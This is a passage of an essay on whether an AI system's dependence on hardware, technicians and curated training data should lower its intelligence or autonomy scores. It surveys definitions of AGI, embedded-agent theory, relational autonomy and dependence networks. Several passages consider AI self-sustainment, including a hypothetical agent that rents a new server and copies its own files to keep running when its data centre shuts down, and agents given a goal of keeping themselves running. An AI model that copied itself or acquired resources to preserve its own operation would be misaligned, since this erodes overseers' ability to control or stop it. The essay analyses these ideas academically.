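| Tokens per second | About 6 | About 190 | About 3 |
| Time for 20,000 tokens of reasoning | 53 minutes | Under 2 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Memory left after loading the weights | 8 GB | 64 GB | 4 GB |
| Text the model can keep in view | About 60,000 tokens | About 490,000 tokens | About 30,000 tokens |
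| If the disk fails | The owner replaces it | A technician replaces it | The machine stops, unless it can switch to a spare |

The model should do equally well on all three when asked why a database query returns every row twice. The wording may differ, because programs usually pick each token partly at random. Processors that add numbers in a different order also make different rounding errors, which can change a close choice between two tokens. "The same answers" therefore has to mean equal success over many questions. In that sense, the premise holds for short questions with no time limit.

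The claim that infrastructure belongs to the deployment and not to the intelligence fails if speed matters. A user who needs the reasoning within ten minutes will get it from the server but not from the laptop. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats speed as one of ten equally weighted parts of general intelligence. It gives GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, 57 per cent, including 3 points for speed, all for reading, writing and arithmetic. If the hardware were too slow for those three tests and nothing else changed, the same model would score 54 per cent.

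Time also matters in Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which defines the best program for a given computer architecture. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes the program as running for a short step, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, a default action takes effect while the program keeps computing. The same program would use the default action more often on a slower machine.

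Too little *memory* can make the answers worse even when there is no deadline. On the laptop, the model can hold an entire 50,000-token program in context, but in the capsule it has to work from a part or a summary. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proves a general limit of this kind, that an agent that is part of the world it acts in has no more capacity than the size of its internal state allows.

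Model size is also a problem, because a model with 400 billion weights would need 800 gigabytes and wouldn't fit on the laptop or in the capsule. Engineers can store each weight less precisely or use a smaller model, but then the machines no longer run the same weights, so the example can't show that one model keeps its intelligence when it moves.

The capsule also has no network, so the model can't search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues would hardly count that as a loss of intelligence, since they think search tools often hide a model's weak recall.

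Defenders of the argument can avoid these complications by comparing two identical server rooms, one with technicians and one that nobody can enter. Both have the same model, speed and memory, and their answers are equally good until a fault needs a technician. Better hardware can make a system more intelligent by some definitions, but having technicians doesn't.

However, this version casts doubt on the claim that dependence differs between deployments. Both rooms need electricity, cooling and, eventually, new disks. The locked room still needs the help that locking the door took away, so it is no more self-sufficient than the staffed one. That need shrinks only if the equipment changes, for example if one room has spare disks and a robot to fit them. No deployment removes the need for a computer and power, but every model has that need, so it can't be used to tell one model from another.

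The argument doesn't cover curated data. All three copies of the model come from the same training on the same data, and moving them doesn't change that. Leaving curated data out of a score therefore needs a separate argument.

### Definitions of intelligence that leave out upkeep

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose levels of artificial general intelligence and six principles for defining it. Under one principle, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", a system qualifies if it can demonstrably do the required tasks, even if nobody ever releases it. They argue that requiring deployment would introduce non-technical obstacles, such as laws, social acceptance and safety concerns. For example, a system that could do an accountant's work would be no less intelligent if the law prohibited its use.

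Applying the principle to data centres extends it from legal and social obstacles to power cuts and broken disks. The extension seems reasonable because "potential" normally assumes that the equipment works, just as a driving examiner doesn't fail a candidate because the car has a flat tyre.

But Morris and colleagues also want tests to approximate deployed rather than ideal performance. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in theory but say it may be only "Competent" in practice, because most people struggle to write prompts that get the best out of it. If an awkward interface can lower performance in practice, so can a server that keeps crashing. Infrastructure is therefore relevant to deployed performance, even though it is irrelevant to another of their concerns.

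Hendrycks and colleagues exclude upkeep from intelligence more explicitly. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they adapt tests that psychologists use on people. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to test the mind, not the parts through which it senses and acts. None of the test's ten parts concerns power, repairs or staff. They separately define "Self-Sustaining AI" as AI that can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they list it among types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. A system could therefore score 100 per cent on their test without being able to keep its own servers running.

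This supports the claim that upkeep isn't part of intelligence, but it doesn't follow that upkeep is part of the deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe self-sustainment as something an AI *can do*, so it could be an ability of the system other than intelligence, a possibility the argument leaves out.

### The oracle and the brain in a vat

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that current language models have general intelligence. They accept that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task, but hold that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. Johnson, writing for their university, reports their view that growing autonomy doesn't make a system more intelligent, though it makes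 responsible design and shared governance more urgent.

They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, because people would call a brain in a vat intelligent. The example also supports the case against counting infrastructure, since the brain would die if nobody looked after the vat, but this dependence wouldn't make it less intelligent while it was alive.

Their comment also contains a possible argument for leaving out curated data. They say that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who needed only one. Similarly, a model's need for enormous amounts of training data might not count against the ability it ends up with.

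Several philosophers replied under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous blog post about the comment. Elisa Freschi objected to the chess example, arguing that the gap between the data a baby needs and the data a model needs is too large to be only a difference in efficiency. She thinks the baby recognises patterns, while the model learns through volume of data.

Will Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence requires the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. If he is right, intelligence requires some self-directedness, and the oracle isn't generally intelligent. The data centre still wouldn't be part of the intelligence, because a model that could form goals on the server could also form them on the laptop.

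Daniel Story's objection weakens the example more. He points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismiss the requirement for a body as a bias towards humans. If motor control counts as a cognitive task, a model connected to a robot arm can do tasks that the same model in the capsule can't. Its general intelligence would then depend partly on its deployment.

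Kenny Easwaran reads Turing as defining intelligence as behaviour that suits the circumstances, which presumably includes being quick enough. A machine that runs the same program much more slowly could then be much less intelligent. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues disagree, and regard speed as a possible product of general intelligence rather than a defining quality. Anyone who sides with Easwaran has to count the difference between the laptop and the server as relevant to intelligence, but not the difference between the two server rooms.

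Tim Maudlin rejects the step from equal answers to equal intelligence. In principle, a big enough look-up table could answer any typed question correctly, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This is a good objection to the premise as it stands, but defenders can fix the premise fairly easily. The three machines also perform the same calculation, so defenders can argue that the same calculation means the same intelligence.

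The revised premise still assumes that it doesn't matter which chips do the calculating. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* comment to functionalism, roughly the view that something is a mind because of what it does rather than what it is made of. The three-machine argument needs a weaker assumption than the comment does, because it requires only that the same model is equally intelligent on two machines, whereas Chen and colleagues compare models with people.

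### What an agent can do and what it may do

Companies that use agents have a practical reason to separate ability from deployment. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil gives each agent two ratings: a *capability* level, from C1 to C5, for what it is technically able to do, and a *permission* level, from A1 to A5, for how much it may do without people. At A1 a person calls on the agent for each small task, at A3 it carries out several steps under supervision, and at A5 it makes decisions within policies that people set in advance. Risk reviewers choose a permission level no higher than the agent's capability level.

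One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal. They run it at A3 because an unchecked repair job could corrupt data downstream. They could run it at A2 instead, where it would only recommend repairs, and would not need to reassess its capability. As in the three-machine example, the deployment can change while the ability stays the same.

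But a system's capability, as distinct from what it is permitted to do, can include more than its model. Zheng and colleagues rate the drilling system as a whole. Each of its sub-agents would get only C3, but the system gets C4 because of how a supervising agent combines them. They deny it C5 because it can't continuously monitor itself and adapt, and because its chains of reasoning are deliberately short. Self-monitoring is the start of self-diagnosis, so at least part of operational self-sufficiency counts as capability here. Their evidence is limited to two systems at their own company, and they have not yet studied how consistently different reviewers would assign the levels.

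Given the same disk logs on the laptop, the server and the capsule, the model should diagnose the fault equally well on all three, because that skill moves with the weights. To act on the diagnosis, it also needs a healthy disk to switch to and permission to use it, which the deployment provides. The argument is therefore wrong to assign a system's ability to look after itself entirely to the deployment, since part of that ability is in the model.

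### Whether software can be intelligent apart from a machine

The three-machine argument treats the model as something that can move from one computer to another and keep its intelligence. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, calls this "computational dualism" because it repeats Descartes' division between mind and body, with software as the mind and hardware as the body. In Bennett's view, software is only a configuration of hardware and does nothing until a machine interprets it.

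Bennett's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that researchers once took to be the upper limit of intelligence. AIXI favours the simplest explanation of its observations, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them on a chosen reference machine. Choosing a different machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant if the agent only has to predict a sequence, but the choice can matter much more if the agent also has to act. He cites work by Leike and Hutter showing that this undermines the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent.

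Bennett expresses the point with three functions. The software is $f_1$, the interpreter that runs it is $f_2$, and the reality in which it pursues its goals, including any body it has, is $f_3$. How well it does is given by

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

so its performance depends on $f_2(f_1)$, the software as interpreted, and never on $f_1$ alone.

Defenders can accept this and keep most of their argument. The weights are $f_1$, and each of the three computers supplies an $f_2$. If all three perform the same calculation, $f_2(f_1)$ is the same on each, and defenders can compare the results without claiming that a file of weights is intelligent by itself. Bennett's formula explains why the example fails when the capsule runs short of memory, since the capsule then performs a different calculation.

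Bennett would probably not accept that as enough, because he favours enactivism, which holds that mind, body and environment are inseparable. On this view, someone who does a sum with pen and paper is thinking partly with the pen and paper. Similarly, a file in which a coding agent keeps notes could be part of its thinking. Extending this to the power station is harder. Changing the intermediate figures on the paper would change the result, whereas electricity and the technician who replaces a dead power supply keep any calculation running without affecting its answer. Even if thinking extends beyond the computer, it needn't extend to the people who maintain the machine.

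### Agents that can die

Orseau and Ring come closer to making survival part of intelligence. In most mathematical theories, an agent exchanges actions and observations with an environment but exists outside it, so nothing in the environment can damage its memory or switch it off. Orseau and Ring put the agent inside the environment, which stores and runs its code and can change or destroy it. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains their idea, at each step the environment may produce a new program for the agent and new hardware to run it on.

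They define an agent's value as

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent at step $t$, meaning its code and memory, and $\pi_{<t}$ is its history before that step. $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces a given next version of the agent. The utility $u$ measures how well things are going, from 0 to 1. $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and the weights add up to 1. The most intelligent agent is the starting program with the highest value among those up to a certain length.

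The example is a world of cells that change by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a patch of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". The agent's utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the agent has to learn to avoid them.

This measure contradicts the claim that intelligence stays the same across the three machines. Suppose utility is 1 in every month that the model runs, and each month of a year has a weight of $1/12$. In the capsule, a disk fails after three months and the model stops for good, so its value is $3/12 = 0.25$. In the data centre, a technician replaces the disk and the value is 1. By this measure, the same starting program is four times as intelligent in the data centre as in the capsule.

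Suppose the capsule contains a better program, which switches to a spare disk and runs all year. Its value is 1, the same as that of the helpless model in the data centre. The value depends on survival, regardless of who brings it about, and reliable technicians count as part of a favourable environment. So although Orseau and Ring give a reason to doubt that intelligence is independent of infrastructure, they give no reason to lower the score of a system whose human help is reliable.

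Their theory is also a long way from a practical test. They say that researchers know far too little about $\rho$, their symbol for the universe we live in, and that the boundary between the agent and its environment may quickly blur or disappear. They concede that for specialised AI their framework may be a step backward from Russell's, because it makes the agent's actions harder to follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) announces work by Fallenstein and Soares on a further difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares agree that an agent inside its environment is more realistic. But in one formal model, such an agent can put off an important task forever if it reasons naively about its own future versions.

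For a practical score, evaluators can take an approach closer to Russell's and state which machine they used. They can then compare two models on the same server, and they don't have to settle whether either would be intelligent without it.

### Why a conclusion about intelligence doesn't settle the autonomy score

Even if depending on a data centre has nothing to do with intelligence, as the argument holds, it could still count against autonomy. The sources that best support the argument treat intelligence and autonomy as separate. Morris and colleagues observe that AGI isn't necessarily synonymous with autonomy, and Chen and colleagues describe an oracle that is highly intelligent but has no autonomy. One can therefore agree with these sources about intelligence and still lower a system's autonomy score because it depends on human maintenance.

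*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) even treats autonomy as a property of the deployment. Its scale measures what a system reliably does under deployment constraints, as distinct from the system's "cognitive endowment", which the test by Hendrycks and colleagues measures. It bases autonomy on how many actions a system takes in a row without interruption, up to a limit, and lists operator minutes and computing time among the resources a run may use. If autonomy is a property of the deployment, the fact that infrastructure also belongs to the deployment is no reason to leave it out of the score.

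The best reply is that people often read autonomy scores as measures of ability. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Readers with this definition in mind may take a lower autonomy score to mean a weaker model, and they would be misled if the score fell only because the model had moved to a building with more technicians. This risk is a good reason to state clearly what a score covers, but it doesn't show that a system with fifty technicians operates without people.

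### Whether supervision would have to go as well

Two developers run the same coding agent. One approves every edit, and the other lets it work alone. The model is equally intelligent in both cases and only the supervision differs, so by the same reasoning as before, supervision belongs to the deployment. Feng and colleagues already treat the autonomy level as a design decision, and Zheng and colleagues could run their drilling system at either A2 or A3. If autonomy scores had to exclude everything that belongs to the deployment, they would also have to exclude user involvement, which would leave most existing scales with almost nothing to measure.

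Defenders might answer that a score should measure potential, meaning how little supervision the agent *would* need if people let it work alone. User involvement would then still count, but the score wouldn't depend on one developer's habits. But this is no reason to count supervision and leave out maintenance. An evaluator could measure maintenance in the same way, by giving the agent the disk logs, a spare server and permission to use it, and recording how much human help it still needed.

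A better answer is that autonomy concerns what a system does, which supervision affects, while maintenance affects only whether it runs. This is consistent and fits most existing scales. However, it amounts to choosing to measure only self-directedness, and the three machines don't support that choice. People who want to know whether a system can run without technicians have no reason to accept it.

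The agent carries on as before without approvals that the developer would have given anyway, but without technicians it stops at the first fault it can't handle. Some approvals prevent failures, and some maintenance is only precautionary. But where maintenance includes interventions, there is at least as much reason to lower the score for it as for routine approvals. Such a score would describe the model in a particular deployment, so the server and the capsule would need separate scores even though they run the same weights.

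## Which kinds of dependence reduce autonomy

A woman with a job, a flat and savings still relies on other people to stay alive. Farmers grow her food, a hospital treats her when she is ill, and a power company keeps her flat lit and heated. Few people would say this makes her any less autonomous. Anyone who wants to leave data centres out of autonomy scores can build an argument on that:

1. People depend on farms, hospitals and power grids.
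2. They are autonomous all the same.
3. Depending on others for the means to keep going therefore doesn't reduce autonomy.
4. AI systems depend on data centres and technicians in the same way.
5. This dependence therefore shouldn't lower their autonomy scores.

Those who think dependence should lower an AI system's autonomy score can point out that some kinds of dependence seem to reduce people's autonomy too. If a woman grows old and needs someone to wash and dress her, French speakers may say she is no longer *autonome*, but that her neighbour still is, even though both eat food from the same farms.

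### Whether the comparison carries over to AI

People who depend on others can still be self-directed, since the farmer doesn't tell the woman where to work or whom to marry. It is less clear that they are self-sufficient. The neighbour counts as independent because she needs only what nearly everyone around her needs, though a hermit who grows his own food might think her helpless. A score of how far a system operates without people can't ignore help just because everyone gets it.

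Chassang and colleagues hold that no AI-based machine is autonomous so far, because every one needs outside energy, maintenance or something like an internet connection. They cite a definition of independent action that rules out outside inputs of material or energy. Humans would also fail that test, since they need food. A standard that everything fails can't be used to rank systems, so their other suggestion is more useful. They borrow three levels of dependence from psychologists who work on autism: partial and discontinuous, partial and continuous, and full. For example, a warehouse robot's need for someone to free a jammed wheel is discontinuous, and a coding agent's need for electricity is continuous.

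The claim that AI systems depend on others *in the same way* as humans has two problems. The first is that human bodies repair much of their own damage. A surgeon can line up the ends of a broken bone, but the patient's body grows the new bone from ordinary food. When a server's power supply fails, a technician does the whole repair with a factory-made part. Moving the work to a spare machine isn't equivalent to healing, because it leaves the system with one fewer working machine.

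The other problem is that people can often change suppliers. The woman can shop elsewhere or ask for a different doctor, though she probably can't choose which cable brings electricity into her building. A coding agent normally can't move itself to another data centre, because the company that runs it makes that choice.

These differences show that people are more self-sufficient than most AI systems. They don't show that a coding agent is less self-directed than a person, since someone whose kidneys have permanently failed and who has only one dialysis clinic nearby can still decide what to study and how to vote. The comparison therefore supports leaving data centres out of a measure of self-directedness, but not out of a measure of self-sufficiency.

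### Support that makes autonomy possible

Several philosophers go further and argue that no one could be autonomous without other people's support. Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) points out that everyone begins life unable to survive alone and most people return to that state through illness, injury or age. In his view, people become independent reasoners only because parents, teachers and others look after them first, so dependence is a normal part of a rational life.

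Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) gathers feminist work on the related idea that people govern themselves as members of families and societies, not as isolated individuals. John Christman, quoted in Baumann (2008), divides such accounts into "relational" ones, which stress caring relationships and intimacy, and "social" ones, which also cover institutions, culture and politics. Fuselli and Mingardo (2024) apply the relational view to Alzheimer's disease and argue that being autonomous doesn't mean being sovereign over oneself or the only author of one's life. Cornelius Castoriadis, quoted in Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, called the idea that autonomy requires freedom from every outside influence "a philosophical fantasy".

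However, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists who think that society constitutes the self deny that autonomy exists.

If the relational view is right, support doesn't simply subtract from autonomy, and the same seems true of machines. Taking away a model's computer wouldn't make it more autonomous, because it would then do nothing. But these philosophers are writing about self-government, which is different from managing without help. None of them thinks that a person with advanced Alzheimer's can manage without carers, and whoever plans the carers' shifts would still need to know how much help she requires.

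### Autonomous from whom, and in what respect

Castelfranchi holds that autonomy is always *from* something and *with respect to* something, so a system can be autonomous in one respect and dependent in another. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) add in *Founding Autonomy* that joining an organisation can reduce an agent's autonomy, but can also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources.

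*A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation* (Schillo and Fischer, 2004) lists the kinds of dependence that Castelfranchi distinguished, which include dependence for information, planning, goals, resources and authority. During the database migration, the coding agent does its own planning, but it depends on the developer for its goal and for permission to touch the live database, and on the data centre for its resources. Schillo and Fischer add "exit autonomy", the freedom to leave an arrangement. The developer can leave her hosting company if her contract allows it, but the agent has no such freedom.

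A later paper from the same institute in Rome, *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), defines dependence in a semi-formal way. Simplified, the definition is

$$\text{Dep}(i, j, \tau) \iff \text{LoPow}(i, \tau) \wedge \text{Pow}(j, \tau)$$

Agent $i$ depends on agent $j$ for task $\tau$ if, at a given time and in given circumstances, $j$ has the power to do the task and $i$ does not. An agent has this power if its skills and resources make success very likely. If $\tau$ is replacing a dead disk, a coding agent that can't do it depends on the technician who can, even if neither knows that the other exists.

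The paper's verbal description, though, also counts resources that $i$ has but finds less convenient to use. By that standard, a household with a working well depends on the water company because turning on a tap is easier. This is too broad for an autonomy score, because help that only saves trouble isn't an intervention.

### Four distinctions

A supplier provides something a system needs, and a controller decides what the system does or how. The clearest example of this distinction comes from the independent living movement, which disabled people started in the United States at the end of the 1960s to protest against life in institutions. The Independent Living Institute notes that its founders needed a good deal of personal assistance. Ratzka (2003) explains in *What is Independent Living* that independence means having the same choice and control in everyday life that other people take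 for granted, not doing everything alone. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities likewise warns in *General comment No. 5* (2017) against equating independent living with carrying out daily activities by oneself.

Suppose two people each need an hour's help to get out of bed. One employs an assistant and tells him to come at nine. The other lives in a home where the staff get everyone up at six. Both receive the same amount of help, but only the first controls when it comes. In an account published by the Independent Living Institute, Pat Israel describes the same contrast in subsidised housing, where some residents can set the hours of their assistance and others have to fit in with the provider. At Le Court, an English residential home, the organisation that provided care also managed the residents' lives. The disability scholar Finkelstein describes the residents'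 struggle to control their own lifestyles and have a say in how the home was run. *From Le Court to Strasbourg* recounts how John Evans built his own way of living with assistants he paid.

A second supplier can make an agent more or less secure, depending on whether the agent needs both. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence* distinguishes OR-dependence, in which any one of several suppliers will do (as when a farmhouse can draw water from the main or a well), from AND-dependence, in which the agent needs all of them. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Adding an interchangeable supplier cuts the time an agent goes without from 1 per cent to $0.01^2$, or 0.01 per cent. If the agent needs both suppliers, that time rises to $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2 per cent. Real suppliers, however, tend to fail together, as when two generators share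 a fuel tank.

An evaluator should record how long a system keeps running after outside support stops, and whether it can start again. An Antarctic station stores enough food and fuel to last a winter without deliveries, while a desktop computer without a battery stops as soon as someone unplugs it. However, the computer will usually restart when power returns, whereas the station's crew can't be revived if they freeze to death.

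**Whether the system can obtain a replacement itself.** A system may have alternative suppliers but be unable to switch to them without help. An adult whose local shop closes can go to another one, but a baby on a street with five shops that sell milk can still go hungry if nobody fetches it.

### The diver, the patient and the prisoner

These distinctions separate a diver who breathes through a hose, a patient on a ventilator who makes all their own decisions, and a prisoner who grows their own food. The details below are assumed, and were chosen to be ordinary.

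| | Diver on an air hose | Patient on a ventilator | Prisoner with a garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what they do | The diver | The patient | The guards |
| Who supplies the need | One crew, through one hose | A power company, an equipment firm and several carers | Nobody, as far as food goes |
| How long they last without support | A minute or so, and longer with an emergency bottle | Minutes without the machine, or hours on its battery if only the mains fails | Not applicable to food |
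| Whether they can replace it | Yes, briefly, by switching to the bottle and surfacing | Only by asking or paying someone | Already grows the food, if the guards leave the garden alone |

Guards decide where the prisoner sleeps and when the cell door opens, without needing to withhold food. A score based only on dependence on supplies would still rank the prisoner as the most autonomous of the three. That ranking is absurd as a judgement about self-direction, but it would be useful to a prison governor who wanted to know what would happen if food deliveries stopped.

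The patient is the opposite case. Chassang and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between decisional and executive autonomy, which are roughly the ability to make a choice and the ability to carry it out. The patient has full decisional autonomy but needs help with much of the executive kind. Ed Roberts, one of the best-known figures in the independent living movement, was a real example. Polio had paralysed him and he slept in an iron lung, yet he helped to change how the United States treated disabled people. Scoring him as barely autonomous would be badly wrong about who ran his life, but a score of fully autonomous would be dangerous to rely on if it were taken to mean that he could operate without people.

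If the equipment firm goes out of business, the patient can phone another one and pay for a new machine. This shows a lot of self-directedness and some skill at managing resources, but the patient still needs people to deliver and connect the machine. Whether this counts as self-sufficiency depends on whether the score measures independence from a particular supplier or from people altogether.

The diver example shows how much a small reserve can matter. The crew's mistake would kill the diver within minutes without the emergency bottle, but a diver who has one can deal with a cut hose alone, though only once and only near enough to the surface. An evaluator who tested the diver for an hour with the hose intact would see the same performance with or without the bottle.

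### When the power to cut off supply becomes control

One might object that supplying what someone depends on tends to bring control over them. The crew can order the diver to the surface because they control the air valve. A carer who could turn off the ventilator has some power over the patient even if he never mentions it, and the patient may hesitate to complain about him. Republican political philosophers, notably Philip Pettit, hold that a person is unfree if someone else has an unchecked power to interfere with her, whether or not he uses it, so a slave is unfree even if the master is kind.

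Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992) similarly argue in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* that one agent's dependence on another predicts the other's power to influence it. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog summary of a book by Conte and Castelfranchi, also traces the limits of agents' autonomy to dependence and influence.

The objection is right about the carer, but the power to stop something is much weaker than the power to steer it. In a handbook chapter on autonomy in AI, Wheeler follows Daniel Dennett in pointing out that an agent can control itself without controlling every force that acts on it. A footballer can score from a free kick in a strong wind, and may even use the wind. Wheeler adds that someone can steer a self-controlling agent by arranging its surroundings so that it predictably does what they want, without destroying its basic claim to autonomy.

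A supplier can steer in this way only if three requirements are met. First, the supplier must be able to see what the dependent party does and make the supply conditional on it. Second, the dependent party, or whoever directs it, must know that the supply is conditional. Third, it must care enough about the supply to change its behaviour. A carer can meet all three requirements, whereas the wind meets none. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence* makes a distinction relevant to the second requirement, between objective dependence, which exists whether or not anyone knows of it, and the dependence that agents believe in, which shapes how they bargain.

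In practice, a supplier that controls an AI system by threatening to cut off its electricity or hosting is likely to do so through the people who direct the system. A coding agent that has no information about its electricity supply can't give in to a threat to cut it off, but the company that runs the agent can. If a hosting company threatened to disconnect every agent that scanned other people's networks, the AI company would probably change its agents' instructions, and the agents would behave differently without ever having received a threat.

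The result would be different if designers gave the agent the goal of keeping itself running, as Sifakis's design for self-care does. The agent could then have its own reason to do what the supplier wanted. A goal that makes a system better at looking after itself could therefore make it easier for the supplier to influence, at least until the system could switch to another supplier.

How strong this control is depends partly on the alternatives. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence* offers a measure of bargaining power that, if one ignores differences in ability, comes to

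$$\sum_{l} \frac{1}{1 + p_l}$$

The sum covers each supplier $l$ that could meet the need and wants something from the customer, and $p_l$ is the number of other customers competing for that supplier's help. An AI company that could rent from three data centres, each with no other customer waiting, would have a value of 3. If it could use only one data centre and four other customers also wanted the space, its value would be $1/5$. An agent with no money or anything else that a supplier wants would have a value of zero, however many data centres there were. Suppliers can also create dependence. The paper describes an agent making another dependent by depriving it of a resource or skill. A hosting company does something similar if it persuades a customer to write software that runs only on the hosting company's chips.

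Someone's ability to cut off an AI system's supply need not lower its score for self-directedness. Feng and colleagues' highest level of autonomy leaves the user with an emergency off-switch, so merely being able to stop the agent doesn't reduce autonomy on their scale. It would be inconsistent to ignore the user's switch but lower the score because the electricity company has one too. Pettit's followers could agree that the two should be treated alike but argue that both should lower the score. They have a point if the score is meant to show whether anyone *could* control the system. But if it is meant to show how far people actually direct the work, the ability to cut off supply should lower it only when someone uses that ability to influence what the system does.

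### Data centres

Power, cooling and network connections supply what a system needs to run and do little else, but a hosting company can also write conditions into its contract and monitor whether customers keep to them. Dependence on a data centre therefore reduces *self-directedness* when the operator uses the contract, or the threat of disconnection, to change what the system does, but not when the operator only keeps the building running.

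*Self-sufficiency* depends more on the other distinctions. A data centre that can switch between the grid and its own generators has OR-dependence for electricity. But its processors need electricity *and* cooling, so a data centre with three power sources can still fail because of one pump. An agent that has to reach a remote database also needs the network. The model may have alternatives that the building lacks, since its operator can keep copies of the weights in several places. These copies help only if the operator has access to other machines that can run the model.

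Batteries and generators determine how long the system can run without the grid. If the batteries carry the load for ten minutes and the generators have fuel for two days, the system can keep running through an overnight power cut but not a week-long one. If both failed during a power cut, the processors would stop at once, but the weights would remain on disk.

For resource management, the most important factor is what the system itself can do about a failure. Suppose an agent has an account with a second hosting company, a budget and permission to spend it. If its first data centre announces a shutdown, the agent can rent a server through an automatic interface, copy its files and keep running. It still depends on other companies' machines, but not on a single supplier or on an engineer to arrange the move. An otherwise identical agent without the account should get a lower value for self-sufficiency,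 even if an engineer would move it just as quickly.

### Human maintenance

A technician who replaces an agent's power supply restores what the agent had and tells it nothing about its task. Relying on such repairs makes the agent less self-sufficient without affecting its self-directedness. Some repairs also change what the agent can do. For example, if the agent keeps hanging while it searches a large log file, an engineer might restart it with the search tool disabled. If she disabled the tool because she disapproved of the search, she was also controlling the agent, and an evaluator should record both the repair and the control.

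If any of twenty technicians can change a disk, the system doesn't depend on one particular person, though it may still need a technician, a spare part and someone with the keys to the building at the same time. A specialised cooling unit may make it depend on one manufacturer's engineers. These risks are very different for someone planning repairs. But in a score of how far the system operates without people, having twenty possible helpers is no better than having one if the system still needs at least one of them.

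How long a system can run without human maintenance is more informative than whether it needs maintenance at all. If the staff are away for a month, a system with a year's worth of spare machines is more self-sufficient than one with none, but over five years both would need people. A self-sufficiency score therefore means little unless the evaluator says how long the staff would be away.

A server that requests a technician still depends on one. An agent with a bank account that chose a maintenance firm, paid its bills and dismissed it for bad work would also depend on technicians. Like Evans with his paid assistants, the agent would have more control over its maintenance but would still need just as many people to do the work.

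## Dependence on curated data and hidden human work

Most data curation is done before anyone measures an agent's autonomy, whereas electricity and repairs are needed while the agent operates. Curated data can still matter to a score of how far a system operates without people, because the model needs new data whenever it has to learn something new, and people do some of the work that users never see while the system is running.

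### What people do before a model is released

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, compare standard training to an assembly line of research engineers and data scientists. Rani and Williams (2026), in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, add the less well-paid people on the line. Both of them work at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, though they write in their own names. For a language model, the line runs roughly like this:

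1. Engineers *collect* an enormous amount of text and code, mostly from the internet.
2. They *filter* it. Software removes some of the false or harmful material, and human moderators look for what the software missed.
3. Workers *write examples*, which are ideal responses to difficult requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
4. Workers *rank* several of the model's answers to the same request. Engineers turn the rankings into a reward, a number that further training tries to increase.
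5. Engineers decide the order of the stages, test the result, adjust the recipe and try again.
6. When the model no longer suits the world it works in, they gather new data and *retrain* it.

Other systems need more *labelling*. For a self-driving car, people mark the pedestrians and road signs in huge numbers of images.

Dupoux and colleagues conclude that learning is "outsourced" to human experts. This claim is stronger than saying that models need data, which children also need. A toddler with a new toy mostly chooses for herself whether to bang it about, watch another child play with it or do what a parent says. In standard training, engineers choose what the model sees, in what order, and whether it learns by imitation or by trial and error.

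### A system that runs its own training

Dupoux and colleagues propose an alternative with three parts. System A learns by observation, for instance by predicting what comes next in a video. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. System M, the "meta-control", does the engineers' job of deciding when to use each and on what material.

System M would not handle the raw data. It would monitor a few signals about how learning is going, such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and open or close connections between the other parts and a memory of past events. It would have three main jobs, all of which have parallels in animals:

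- *Selecting input.* Infants attend longest to sequences of medium complexity, which gives them a curriculum without anyone having written one.
- *Changing what counts as success.* An animal in unfamiliar surroundings explores more, and one that knows its surroundings sticks to what has worked.
- *Switching mode.* During sleep, the brain shuts off most movement and sensation and replays memories.

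A coding agent built this way might detect that it kept mispredicting how a new database behaved. It could then read the documentation, try commands on a scratch copy, and review its failures overnight. With today's agents, engineers would do most of this work by assembling new training examples.

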